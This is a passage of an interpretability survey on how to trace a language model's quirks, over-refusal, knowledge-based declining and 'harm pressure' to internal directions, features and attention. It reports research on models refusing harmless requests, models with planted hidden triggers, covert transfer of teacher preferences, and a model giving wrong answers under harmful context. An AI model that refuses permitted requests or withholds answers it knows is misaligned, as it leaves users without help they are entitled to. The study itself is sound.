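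Adding the student vector to the original model made it express the preference without any fine-tuning. For the reverse test, Blank and colleagues used the same kind of replacement as Minder and colleagues, setting the student's component along the vector to the original model's value. This removed over half of the preference. The abstract's claim that subliminal learning is "primarily" due to a single vector is fair, but up to half of the behaviour survived. They made the replacement at only one layer, so later layers may have restored part of the preference.

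The researchers also left the teacher's instruction in place but removed the teacher vector from its activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. The researchers could use steering to test a training cause because they controlled the model that produced the data. Such a test is rarely possible with a fixation found in a released model.

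Of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tried on a Qwen model, steering could not induce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't acquire one either. Steering did induce a preference for peacocks, but students acquired it only when they trained for ten passes over the data instead of two. Students also learned random vectors from teachers steered with them, but picked up no recognisable trait as a result. The preferences passed to students only under LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, and not when training adjusted all the weights, which limits how far the result extends to commercial models.

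A preference in the student doesn't reveal how the teacher got it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) planted preferences with system prompts and with steering vectors, and both methods worked. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), steered teachers passed on animal preferences more strongly than prompted ones across four models, and prompting gave noisy results.

The teacher's bias can sometimes be recovered from the numbers, though. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt that would make the training answers more likely. For number data from biased teachers, some of the prompts it found included the animal's name, which never appears in the data. SALVE was less reliable when the bias came from steering, perhaps because a more general prompt sometimes fitted the numbers better.

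The source of a fixation can also be hard to find because it is split between two stages of training. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented character who loves both owls and acacia trees. When asked about their own favourite tree, the models never chose the acacia. After fine-tuning on answers that named the owl as their favourite animal and didn't mention trees, they began to show a preference for acacias. The same happened with two other invented characters, and the preference left out of fine-tuning appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Fine-tuning one of the models on cats instead of owls left the acacia rate at 0%, and fine-tuning on eagles raised it to only 9%.

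The links can also form a chain. One set of documents connected the first trait to a second, and another set connected the second to a third. Hahm and colleagues checked that no document described the first and third traits together, but fine-tuning on the first still brought out the third in 64% to 100% of answers. Someone who noticed the acacias and looked through the latest training data would find only owls. They would also have to search the earlier data and look for connections between documents.

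### Auditing with neurons

Comparing the original and fine-tuned models neuron by neuron requires no dictionary, because each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Shone and Dunlap applied this method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026) to models with hidden triggers, models that had turned hostile after narrow training, and subliminal-learning models. They looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and built auditing methods that start from the weights. They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. If that holds more widely, a fixation might show up as neurons with their existing functions firing in the wrong contexts.

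Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, answers the objection that neurons respond to too many unrelated things by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label describes only when it is active and doesn't mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

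This is a promising way to get candidates when investigating a fixation, but it is unclear whether it would work on a habit that arose by accident. The audited models all had planted behaviours, and if their training was as narrow as that of the models Minder and colleagues studied, the changes it made may be unusually easy to find.

### Tracing a fixation step by step

Suppose an assistant keeps mentioning lighthouses. A researcher asks it 200 questions that have nothing to do with the sea, and 18 of the answers mention one. The previous release does so once in 200. (These numbers are invented, as are those below.)

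To check the prompt, she reruns the questions without the system prompt or any saved memories or documents that the product adds to the input. If the count drops to 1, she has a case like Grok's and can look for the responsible sentence by deleting one passage at a time. If it stays near 18, the added text is not the cause. A drop to 8 would suggest that a prompt is bringing out a habit that training also strengthened, as the Nerdy prompt did.

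**Finding the active direction.** She records activations in the words before each mention of a lighthouse and compares them with activations in answers that don't mention one. The candidates can be dictionary features, neurons or a contrast vector, and attribution helps rank them. She should also look well before the word. A feature active only on the token before "lighthouse" may have more to do with writing the word than with the reason for bringing it up. That reason could be a liking for metaphors about guidance, or something unrelated to lighthouses. In a test of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, Anthropic used a model that put chocolate into every recipe because of a hidden motivation, which also drove dozens of other odd habits. Removing a chocolate feature from that model would have left that motivation in place.

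To remove the direction's effect, she runs the model on a fresh set of questions and, at several layers, replaces the activations' component along the direction with its value in the previous release. If the number of answers mentioning lighthouses falls from 18 to 5, but only to 17 when she edits control directions that disturb the model equally, the direction accounts for most of the habit. She then reads the answers, because if they now mention beacons, the edit has removed a word but not the fixation. The edited model should also still be able to explain what a lighthouse is when asked.

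If the developer has kept a copy of the model from each stage of training, she can ask every copy the same questions and count the mentions of lighthouses. Counts of 1, 1, 14 and 18 would suggest that the fixation came from the third stage. She can then run the copies from before and after that stage on the same unrelated web text, subtract the earlier activations from the later ones, and steer with the difference. Lighthouses in the output would be good evidence that the third stage added the fixation. Their absence would be only weak evidence against it, because broad training leaves faint traces in the activations.

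To find the training cause, she counts mentions of lighthouses in the third stage's examples and checks whether any reward scored answers with lighthouses above other answers to the same question. She can test the word's effect on the score by swapping it for another metaphor and scoring the answer again. If the data contain no lighthouses, she should find out whether another copy of the model wrote the data, and whether that copy had the same fixation. She should also search earlier stages for documents that connect lighthouses with whatever the third stage was teaching. She then repeats the third stage without the suspect examples or reward. If the new model mentions a lighthouse in about 1 answer out of 200, she has found the training cause. If it still does so in 14 out of 200, she has to keep searching, even if removing the direction worked perfectly.

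## Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Someone investigating it has a candidate direction from the start, because researchers have known since 2024 how to find a direction that makes chat models refuse. For a fixation, they would first have to work out which concept is involved. Finding the refusal direction is easier than determining what it represents, which might be the danger of a request, the act of declining one, or several things at once.

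### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations on the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's request and the model's answer, because by then the model has processed the whole request. At each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted the mean activation for the harmless instructions from the mean for the harmful ones. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on other instructions.

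Adding this vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 7B normally lists three physical benefits of yoga when asked, but with the vector added it declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction weakens refusals of harmful requests too, so it is involved in the refusals developers want as well as the mistaken ones.

In the yoga reply, steering may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous and refuse for that reason. Or steering may have made it refuse, and it then wrote a reason to match. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the models normally refuse nearly all harmful requests, so the two averages differed both in how harmful the requests were and in whether the model was about to refuse.

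### From a refused prompt to one word

A researcher can use the direction for diagnosis by measuring how far a refused prompt's activation lies along it, looking for the words that push it there, and shifting the activation slightly to see whether the refusal rate changes. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took all three steps with eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters.

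They built the direction from single words rather than whole requests. They appended 24 harm words to each of 96 prompts and, for comparison, appended a harmless word of similar length each time, such as "garden" for "bomb". For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, the difference between the two activations just before the answer is

$$D_{pw} = h^{\mathrm{harm}}_{pw} - h^{\mathrm{neutral}}_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

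Here $\mu$ is the average difference over all prompts and word pairs, which serves as the direction. $A_p$ is the average for prompt $p$ minus $\mu$, $B_w$ is the average for word pair $w$ minus $\mu$, and $I_{pw}$ is the remainder. In Qwen3.5-4B, these four parts made up 30%, 32%, 15% and 23% of the squared length of the differences, respectively. So harm words share a large effect, but more than half of a word's effect depends on the prompt it appears in.

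The difference predicted whether refusals would rise much better when measured just before the answer (a correlation of 0.65) than at the harm word's own token (about 0.2). A researcher who looks only at the activation on "kill" could easily miss the effect.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B along the direction. They took the ten words that moved it furthest on ordinary harmless prompts and appended them to 20 prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request, so it was arguably refusing a different request that mentioned something alarming.

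Their synonym test is fairer because it keeps each prompt's meaning. They took harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a large test set, that a model refused, and used the direction to find the word most responsible for each refusal. Replacing that word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that barely affected the direction changed the rate by at most 2 points. Two language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning, so some of the reworded requests may have been slightly milder than the originals.

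The synonym test shows that something in the prompt causes the refusals. To test for a cause inside the model, Zhang and colleagues pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations away from refusal by half of $\mu$ at the last two tokens before the answer. Refusals of the harmless OR-Bench prompts fell from 88.6% to 85.7%. An equal push toward refusal raised refusals of 256 other harmless prompts by 5.8 percentage points. Pushes along random directions had much less effect, even when scaled to disturb the model's predictions equally. The direction therefore affects refusal, but a push this small left nearly all the mistaken refusals in place.

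A model may refuse harmless requests because of how the examples that taught it to refuse were phrased. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines what is left of harmful training examples after the openly harmful words are removed. For example, if many harmful examples began with "Give me step-by-step instructions", that phrase alone could become a cue for refusal. The paper reports that harmless prompts the model refuses have activations closer to those of these leftover cues than harmless prompts it accepts do. This is only a correlation, so a researcher would also want to retrain the model on examples in which harmless requests use the same phrases and see whether the refusals stop.

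### When the user sounds distressed

A model can also refuse a request because of words that have nothing to do with its content. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests and wrote two versions of each, one with a calm opening ("I feel composed. My body feels settled.") and one with a distressed opening ("I feel overwhelmed. My body feels tense."). A human evaluator and GPT-4o rated the distressed openings 2.73 points higher on a five-point scale of distress. In a sample of 64 pairs, they found no change in what the request asked for.

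The researchers used half of the requests to find a refusal direction and the other half to test it. For each layer, they trained a probe on the activation just before the answer to predict whether the model would refuse a calmly worded request. They used the weights of the best probe as the refusal direction. They also trained a sparse autoencoder at the best probe's layer and selected the 32 features whose directions aligned most closely with the refusal direction.

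On harmless requests, distressed wording moved both models further along the refusal direction. Harmful requests showed no such consistent shift. The researchers also measured the start of the answer with a score:

$$M = \log \sum_{t \in \mathrm{refuse}} e^{g_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathrm{comply}} e^{g_t}$$

The model gives each possible first token $t$ a score $g_t$. One sum covers a fixed list of tokens that typically open a refusal, and the other covers a fixed list that typically open an answer. $M$ is therefore the log odds of starting with a refusal rather than an answer. It rose by 0.73 on Llama 3.1 8B and by 3.23 on Qwen3 8B, so the typical odds roughly doubled on Llama and grew about 25-fold on Qwen.

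Finally, they computed the average change that distress caused in the 32 features and subtracted it, without rescaling it, from the activations of distressed requests. For comparison, they similarly shifted the activations along the refusal direction and along a random one.

| Harmless requests refused | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm wording | 17.19% | 6.25% |
| Distressed wording | 21.35% | 22.91% |
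| Distressed, shift in 32 features reversed | 18.75% | 17.97% |
| Distressed, pushed back along the refusal direction | 21.35% | 18.75% |
| Distressed, pushed along a random direction | 19.53% | 21.09% |

The effect of distress is clear on Qwen, where it adds around 20 refusals in 128 requests. On Llama it adds only a handful.

The reversal is less convincing than it looks, partly because the percentages seem to mix two kinds of average. The study's separate refusal counts for its three sources of requests add up to 25 of 128 distressed requests for Llama (19.53%) and 27 of 128 for Qwen (21.09%), exactly the figures in the random-direction row. So the random push probably left the number of refusals unchanged, as a control should. But by the same count, reversing the shift removed about four of Qwen's 27 refusals and perhaps one of Llama's 25.

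The single direction also did poorly at causing refusal in Qwen. When the researchers pushed calm requests towards refusal by one standard deviation, Qwen refused 8.85% of the harmless ones, the same rate as with a random direction. In Llama, the refusal direction raised the rate to 23.96%, while a random one lowered it slightly.

Miao and colleagues got much larger reductions by multiplying the reversal by 20 on Llama and by 10 on Qwen, which brought refusals of distressed requests down to 7.29% on both. They warn that these results don't measure how much of the over-refusal the features cause. On Llama, for example, the stronger reversal also removed refusals that distress had not caused, because 7.29% is well below the 17.19% of calm requests that the model refused.

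The refusals suggest another explanation. Llama gave advice on writing a story about a deception when the user sounded calm. When the user sounded distressed, it said it couldn't help and suggested a mental health professional. The model may have been responding to an apparent crisis rather than to any danger in the request. A researcher could test this by building a direction for distress in the user and checking whether removing it restores the answer. Including the requests with no statement of feeling would also help, since few people begin a question by saying they feel calm.

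### Several kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides danger. A request may be incomplete, ask for something the model can't do or doesn't know, or assume the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including over-refusal, in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

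Yet adding almost any of them had the same effect. The researchers tested each direction on 200 prompts, half of which the unsteered model refused. With each of the 11 directions, the steered Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Steering this strong leaves little room for differences between directions to show, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The one clear exception was in the Qwen model, where the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at about half, the same as without steering.

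The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it wasn't human. The direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and the safety directions made it warn about harm or illegality.

To see why such different directions act alike, Joad and colleagues looked for dictionary features that were active more often when a model correctly refused than when it correctly answered. A small core appeared in all the categories. Many others appeared in only one or a few and matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with the top ten features for a category again increased refusals of every kind, while random features had a much weaker effect. The shared core would explain why each direction can make the model refuse, and the remaining features why the wording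 differs.

This weakens the sufficiency test for over-refusal. If a model refuses a harmless chemistry question, and adding the safety direction produces more refusals, the researcher has learned little about what caused the original refusal, since adding the direction for incomplete requests might also have produced more. The wording of the refusal is better evidence, and so is measuring which category's features were active before it. Removing the safety direction is also more informative than adding it, because without it the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

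Over-refusal may have several causes, depending on the task. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, to perform on alarming text. One prompt asked for the sentiment of the question "How to kill a person?" Some of the other examples are more debatable, such as translating a question about making a toxic gas. They subtracted the mean activation for harmless prompts that the model answered from the mean for those it refused. At layer 17, the resulting over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the general refusal direction. Squaring this gives about 0.17, so only about a sixth of the over-refusal direction's squared length lies along the general one.

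The direction also varied between tasks. A refused translation request resembled other translation requests more than it resembled a refused harmful request. Maskey and colleagues conclude that correcting over-refusal requires a separate intervention for each task. But the differences between refused and answered prompts within a task were small and therefore noisy, and noise alone would make the directions for different tasks look less alike.

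### Harmful, or only refused?

In the earlier example of the stuck process, the model may have mistaken the request for a violent one, or it may have refused without representing any danger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that the second can happen in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In three open models, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat format before the answer, where researchers usually measure refusal.

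At each place, they computed the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then scored other requests by which mean they were closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\mathrm{refused\ harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\mathrm{accepted\ harmless}})$$

An activation with a similarity of 0.5 to the harmful mean and 0.7 to the harmless mean scores −0.2, so it is closer to the harmless group. The most useful cases for diagnosis were harmless requests that the models refused, taken from XSTest, a hand-written test set. At the last token of the request, these scored on average as harmless. A few tokens later, just before the answer, their scores placed them with the refused requests. So the models had represented the requests as harmless but still refused them.

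This seems to conflict with Maskey and colleagues' finding that refused harmless prompts stayed close to answered ones of the same kind, even at the final token. But the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues only checked which of two averages was closer, while Maskey and colleagues compared prompts from several tasks, and the task accounted for most of the variation.

Subtracting the means at each place gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

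Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task on which the two would have opposite effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the unsteered model should answer "No". If a direction represents harmfulness, adding it should change the answer to "Certainly". If it represents refusal, the answer should stay "No", since "No" is closer to a refusal than "Certainly" is. The harmfulness and refusal directions in Qwen2 had these effects, and the results were similar in the other models.

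The test gives stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to the word that a general push towards refusing would have made less likely, so it must do something other than push the model to refuse. Steering along the refusal direction left the answer unchanged, as a useless vector also would. But steering the opposite way tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless requests, so the refusal direction may control something fairly shallow, such as whether an answer starts agreeably.

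For the stuck process, a researcher would take both readings. If the request scores as harmful at its last token, the model has misjudged it, and training examples that use "kill" in the computing sense might help. If it scores as harmless there and the refusal signal appears only afterwards, the model already represents the request as harmless, and the fix has to change how the model acts on that. Zhao and colleagues based their averages on particular datasets, so the scores may also reflect a prompt's style. It would be sensible to check them first on similarly worded requests whose danger is obvious.

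In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested one reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and found that its refusals also depended partly on the written reasoning.

### What else a refusal feature does

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested whether dictionary features offer a cleaner measure of refusal than an average over many prompts. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They then listed the features active while the model refused one clearly dangerous request, which left fewer than 100 candidates. When they clamped the candidates to high values, feature 22373 increased refusals most consistently.

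Clamping was intended to make the model safer, and the model did refuse more unsafe prompts. But it also refused far more safe ones and got worse at tasks unrelated to safety. The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that advised the model to consider safety before answering. MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

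| Setting | Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | Safe prompts refused, XSTest | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Cautious system prompt | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the test questions, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. With the feature clamped to 12, the model attempted the mathematics problems but got most of them wrong. Caution by itself also doesn't seem to make a model less capable. The system prompt led to more mistaken refusals on XSTest than either clamp did, but it hardly changed the model's scores on the three general tests.

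O'Brien and colleagues suggest that features involved in refusal may be entangled with general abilities. A refusal feature might take part in several computations, one of which affects refusal. Its direction might also overlap with those of features needed for arithmetic or recall, so that raising it sharply disturbs them too. Or clamping the feature might damage the model in general. Raising unrelated features by the same amount would help identify general damage. If this lowers the scores just as much, the drop is weak evidence of a specific link between refusal and general abilities.

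On any of these explanations, "refusal" is at best an incomplete label for feature 22373. The researchers chose it because it was active during a refusal and increased refusals when they raised it, but a feature with other functions could meet both criteria. Suppose it is active when Phi-3 Mini refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. Before naming it as the cause, a researcher should measure it on mathematics problems and on technical questions that the model answers. If it is just as active there, its activity doesn't explain the refusal. If it is active mainly on the refused questions, the researcher can try lowering it on those questions alone and check that the model's answers are correct.

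## Declining for lack of knowledge, and withholding a known answer

A model can decline to answer a harmless question because it doesn't know the answer. It can also represent the right answer internally and still give a wrong one, for instance after the user says they plan to hurt someone. Anthropic's researchers traced both behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found different mechanisms behind them.

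### "I don't know" as the default

Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text it is given. It completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although the name is unfamiliar. Training on next-token prediction encourages such guesses, since a sentence like this nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asks the chat assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

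The researchers used circuit tracing to learn what prevents the guess. They worked backwards from the first word of the apology, using attribution to link each feature to the later ones it influenced. In the resulting graph, features for sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards an apology.

Features that are active on almost any chat prompt activate the can't-answer features. Declining therefore seems to be the default, and something has to suppress it before the model can answer. Features for unfamiliar names make declining more likely. When a question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the can't-answer features, and the model answers "Basketball".

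Because the graph only estimates what drives what, the researchers checked it by steering:

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise the known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Lower the known-answer features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise the unfamiliar-name features | Not enough to make the model decline |

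The first two results fit the account, but the third doesn't, because features that promote declining should make the model decline when they are strong enough. Perhaps the features for Jordan keep suppressing the can't-answer group. Most of the interventions also needed strengths well above the features' natural values, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

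### When the switch misfires

This account may explain some hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

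Several of the features active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. The model apparently represented the name as known and suppressed its default of declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall a paper. Once it was going to answer, a famous paper in the right field was a reasonable guess.

Lowering the known-answer features far enough made the model decline the question about Karpathy. This is better evidence of necessity than making it invent a sport for Batkin. Raising the same features for Batson made the model invent an answer, and the effect grew as the strength increased. But these are single prompts, and other hallucinations may have other causes. For example, a model could accurately recall a false statement it learned from its training data.

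Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. They looked for dictionary features that were active on one group but not the other, whatever the type of entity. The best unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

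They steered the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of them. Raising the known-entity feature only slightly reduced the number it declined, although in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player. The steering strengths were about twice the length of the activations, so the steering may have damaged the model.

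The removal test is more convincing. Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no layer could write anything along the unknown-entity direction, and the model declined far fewer questions. Steering had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

It is less clear how the feature makes a model decline. Some attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, fetch facts from the tokens of a name. They normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names. So a steered model might decline because it represents the name as unfamiliar, or because it can no longer fetch the fact.

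The dictionaries came from the base models, which had no chat training, yet their features affected refusals in the chat models. This suggests that chat training connected an existing representation of familiarity to a new behaviour. If an investigator finds such a feature active before an odd refusal, the feature may have existed before chat training.

### Two grounds for declining

"I don't have that information" and "I can't share that information" are similar answers given for different reasons. To compare them, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of four closely matched questions for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one set, two questions ask for a fictional character's phone number, which doesn't exist, and the number of a woman in the user's apartment building, which is private. The other two are answerable and ask for the numbers of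 the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

The researchers tested three open chat models and a version of each that they had fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal. They kept the 213 question sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended. At each layer, they contrasted the refused questions with their answerable versions to get one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. The highest cosine similarity between the two directions at any layer was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model.

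That is higher than Joad and colleagues typically found between categories of refusal. Matching the topics and choosing the best layer probably raised it. But part of the overlap may come from an irrelevant difference between people and institutions that the matching added to both directions. In the example, each answerable version replaces a person with an institution, and the instructions for writing the questions encouraged this for both kinds.

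Son and colleagues split each direction into a shared part and a remainder. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, $c$ is the direction halfway between them and $u$ is at right angles to $c$, then

$$\hat d^{K} = \cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\;c + \sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\;u, \qquad \hat d^{S} = \cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\;c - \sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\;u$$

where $K$ stands for knowledge and $S$ for safety, and all the directions have length 1. With a cosine similarity of 0.75, the shared part has length 0.94 and the remainder 0.35. The lengths follow from the similarity, so they aren't separate evidence of overlap. The two remainders are also exact opposites. Steering towards "I don't know" along this axis is therefore the same as steering away from "I'm not allowed to".

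In another test, a classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable versions was also 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge questions. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety questions, where guessing gives 50%. To explain the difference, Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in its last layers. A simpler possible explanation is that the knowledge classifier relied on signs that a name is made up, which the safety questions don't contain.

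Steering with either full direction generally made the models decline more of the answerable questions. The effect was large in the fine-tuned Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Since each direction consists mostly of what the two directions share, this doesn't show that the reason for declining matters.

Son and colleagues steered with the remainders alone to see whether this also changes the stated reason for refusing. On one matched pair of refused questions, pushing towards the knowledge end made the model talk more about missing information, and pushing towards the safety end made it talk more about safety. They don't count how often this happens. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tests a similar change of wording in Gemma 2 9B at several steering strengths, with random directions as controls. Control over the stated reason can be imprecise, though. In *When Visual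 Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), steering models that process images made them decline more often for lack of evidence, but also made them give generic refusals and answer some questions they had previously declined.

A model's stated reason for declining is evidence of the cause, but it needs checking. If a model says it has no information about a drug, a researcher can ask for the same fact in an innocuous context. A correct answer would show that the model has the information, and the researcher can then look for what kept the model from using it.

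### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two answer choices each, and it got all of them right. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They call this effect harm pressure and present the work as preliminary.

An accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% that guessing between two choices would give. A model that withheld the right answer every time would score near zero, because it would have to pick the wrong one. So the model may have been choosing almost at random, or it may have reliably withheld the right answer to about half of the questions. Repeating each question with the choices swapped would help distinguish these two possibilities.

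Goel and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as true. To test this, they measured a feature that is normally active on correct answers, summing its activity over the tokens of each choice. The harmful context weakened the feature, but it was still stronger on the right answer in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented the right answer as correct.

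The other two explanations are that the model selects the right answer but swaps it for the wrong one in a late layer, or that it never selects the right answer. The researchers had to examine the model's attention to decide between them.

### Why a head attends where it does

For each pair of tokens, an attention head computes a score that determines how much information it carries from the earlier token, called the key, to the current one, called the query. Earlier attribution graphs took these scores as given. For a multiple-choice question, such a graph might show that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B", which isn't much of an explanation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by breaking each score down into pairs of features:

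$$s = h_q^\top W h_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(d_i^\top W d_j\right)$$

Here $h_q$ and $h_k$ are the activations at the query and the key, $W$ is a matrix of the head's learned weights, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of features $i$ and $j$ at the two tokens. The approximation leaves out fixed offsets and anything the dictionary doesn't capture. Each term is a product, so a pair of features affects the score only if both are active.

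In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a query feature for needing to give an answer combines with a key feature for "correct answer" and raises the score of the right choice. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by weakening the correct-answer feature on one choice and adding it to another, which changed the model's answer.

Goel and colleagues found that under harm pressure, the heads that select answers often attended to the wrong choice, which ruled out a late swap as the main explanation. The positive interaction remained, but a negative one now competed with it. The negative interaction was between key features that detect harm and a query feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.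 The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature.

An invented example shows how this can favour the wrong answer:

| Contribution to the attention score | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Needing an answer × correct answer | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse and redirect × harm detected | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Without the second row, the right answer gets about seven times as much attention as the wrong one, because attention grows exponentially with the score. With the second row included, the wrong answer gets slightly more. This requires the harm features to be more active on the right answer, since lowering both scores equally would not change the ratio of attention.

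The researchers then steered against the refuse-and-redirect feature, and accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. Damage to the model is unlikely to explain this improvement. But steering may have pushed the feature below zero, which would reverse its effect. In the example, changing its strength from 1 to −1 would turn the −2.5 into +2.5, and the head would favour the right answer partly because it looks harmful. Setting the feature to exactly zero would rule this out.

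They also tried changing the harm features. Raising one on the wrong answer brought accuracy to 81%, as expected from the mechanism. Lowering it on the right answer should have helped too, but didn't consistently. The researchers suggest that the model may represent harm through many features across many layers, so that when one is lowered, enough others remain to represent it. The dictionary's errors also interact with the refusal feature in ways the researchers haven't worked out.

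### What tracing adds to steering

Steering alone would have shown that lowering a refusal feature restores the right answers, but not whether the feature had changed what the model represents as true, reversed its choice in a late layer or disrupted attention. Tracing distinguished between these three explanations and suggested a narrower experiment. When the researchers steered only the query side of some middle-layer heads and let the rest of the computation respond, accuracy recovered just as well. This ties the effect to those heads much more closely than steering the whole activation does.

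Goel and colleagues had asked whether the model reasons in several steps about how to withhold an answer. In the mechanism they traced, interference with attention is enough to produce the errors, so the model need not be giving wrong answers on purpose. They haven't ruled out such reasoning, though, because their account leaves some errors and interactions unexplained.

Tracing also requires steering, because an attention score can look important but have little effect on the answer. Kamath and colleagues found that when they suppressed a mechanism in some heads, later heads apparently compensated, so they had to steer many heads to change the result. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, they had to steer fewer than half as many. They also still have to look by hand for the negative interactions that keep a head from attending somewhere, which were the important interactions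 under harm pressure.

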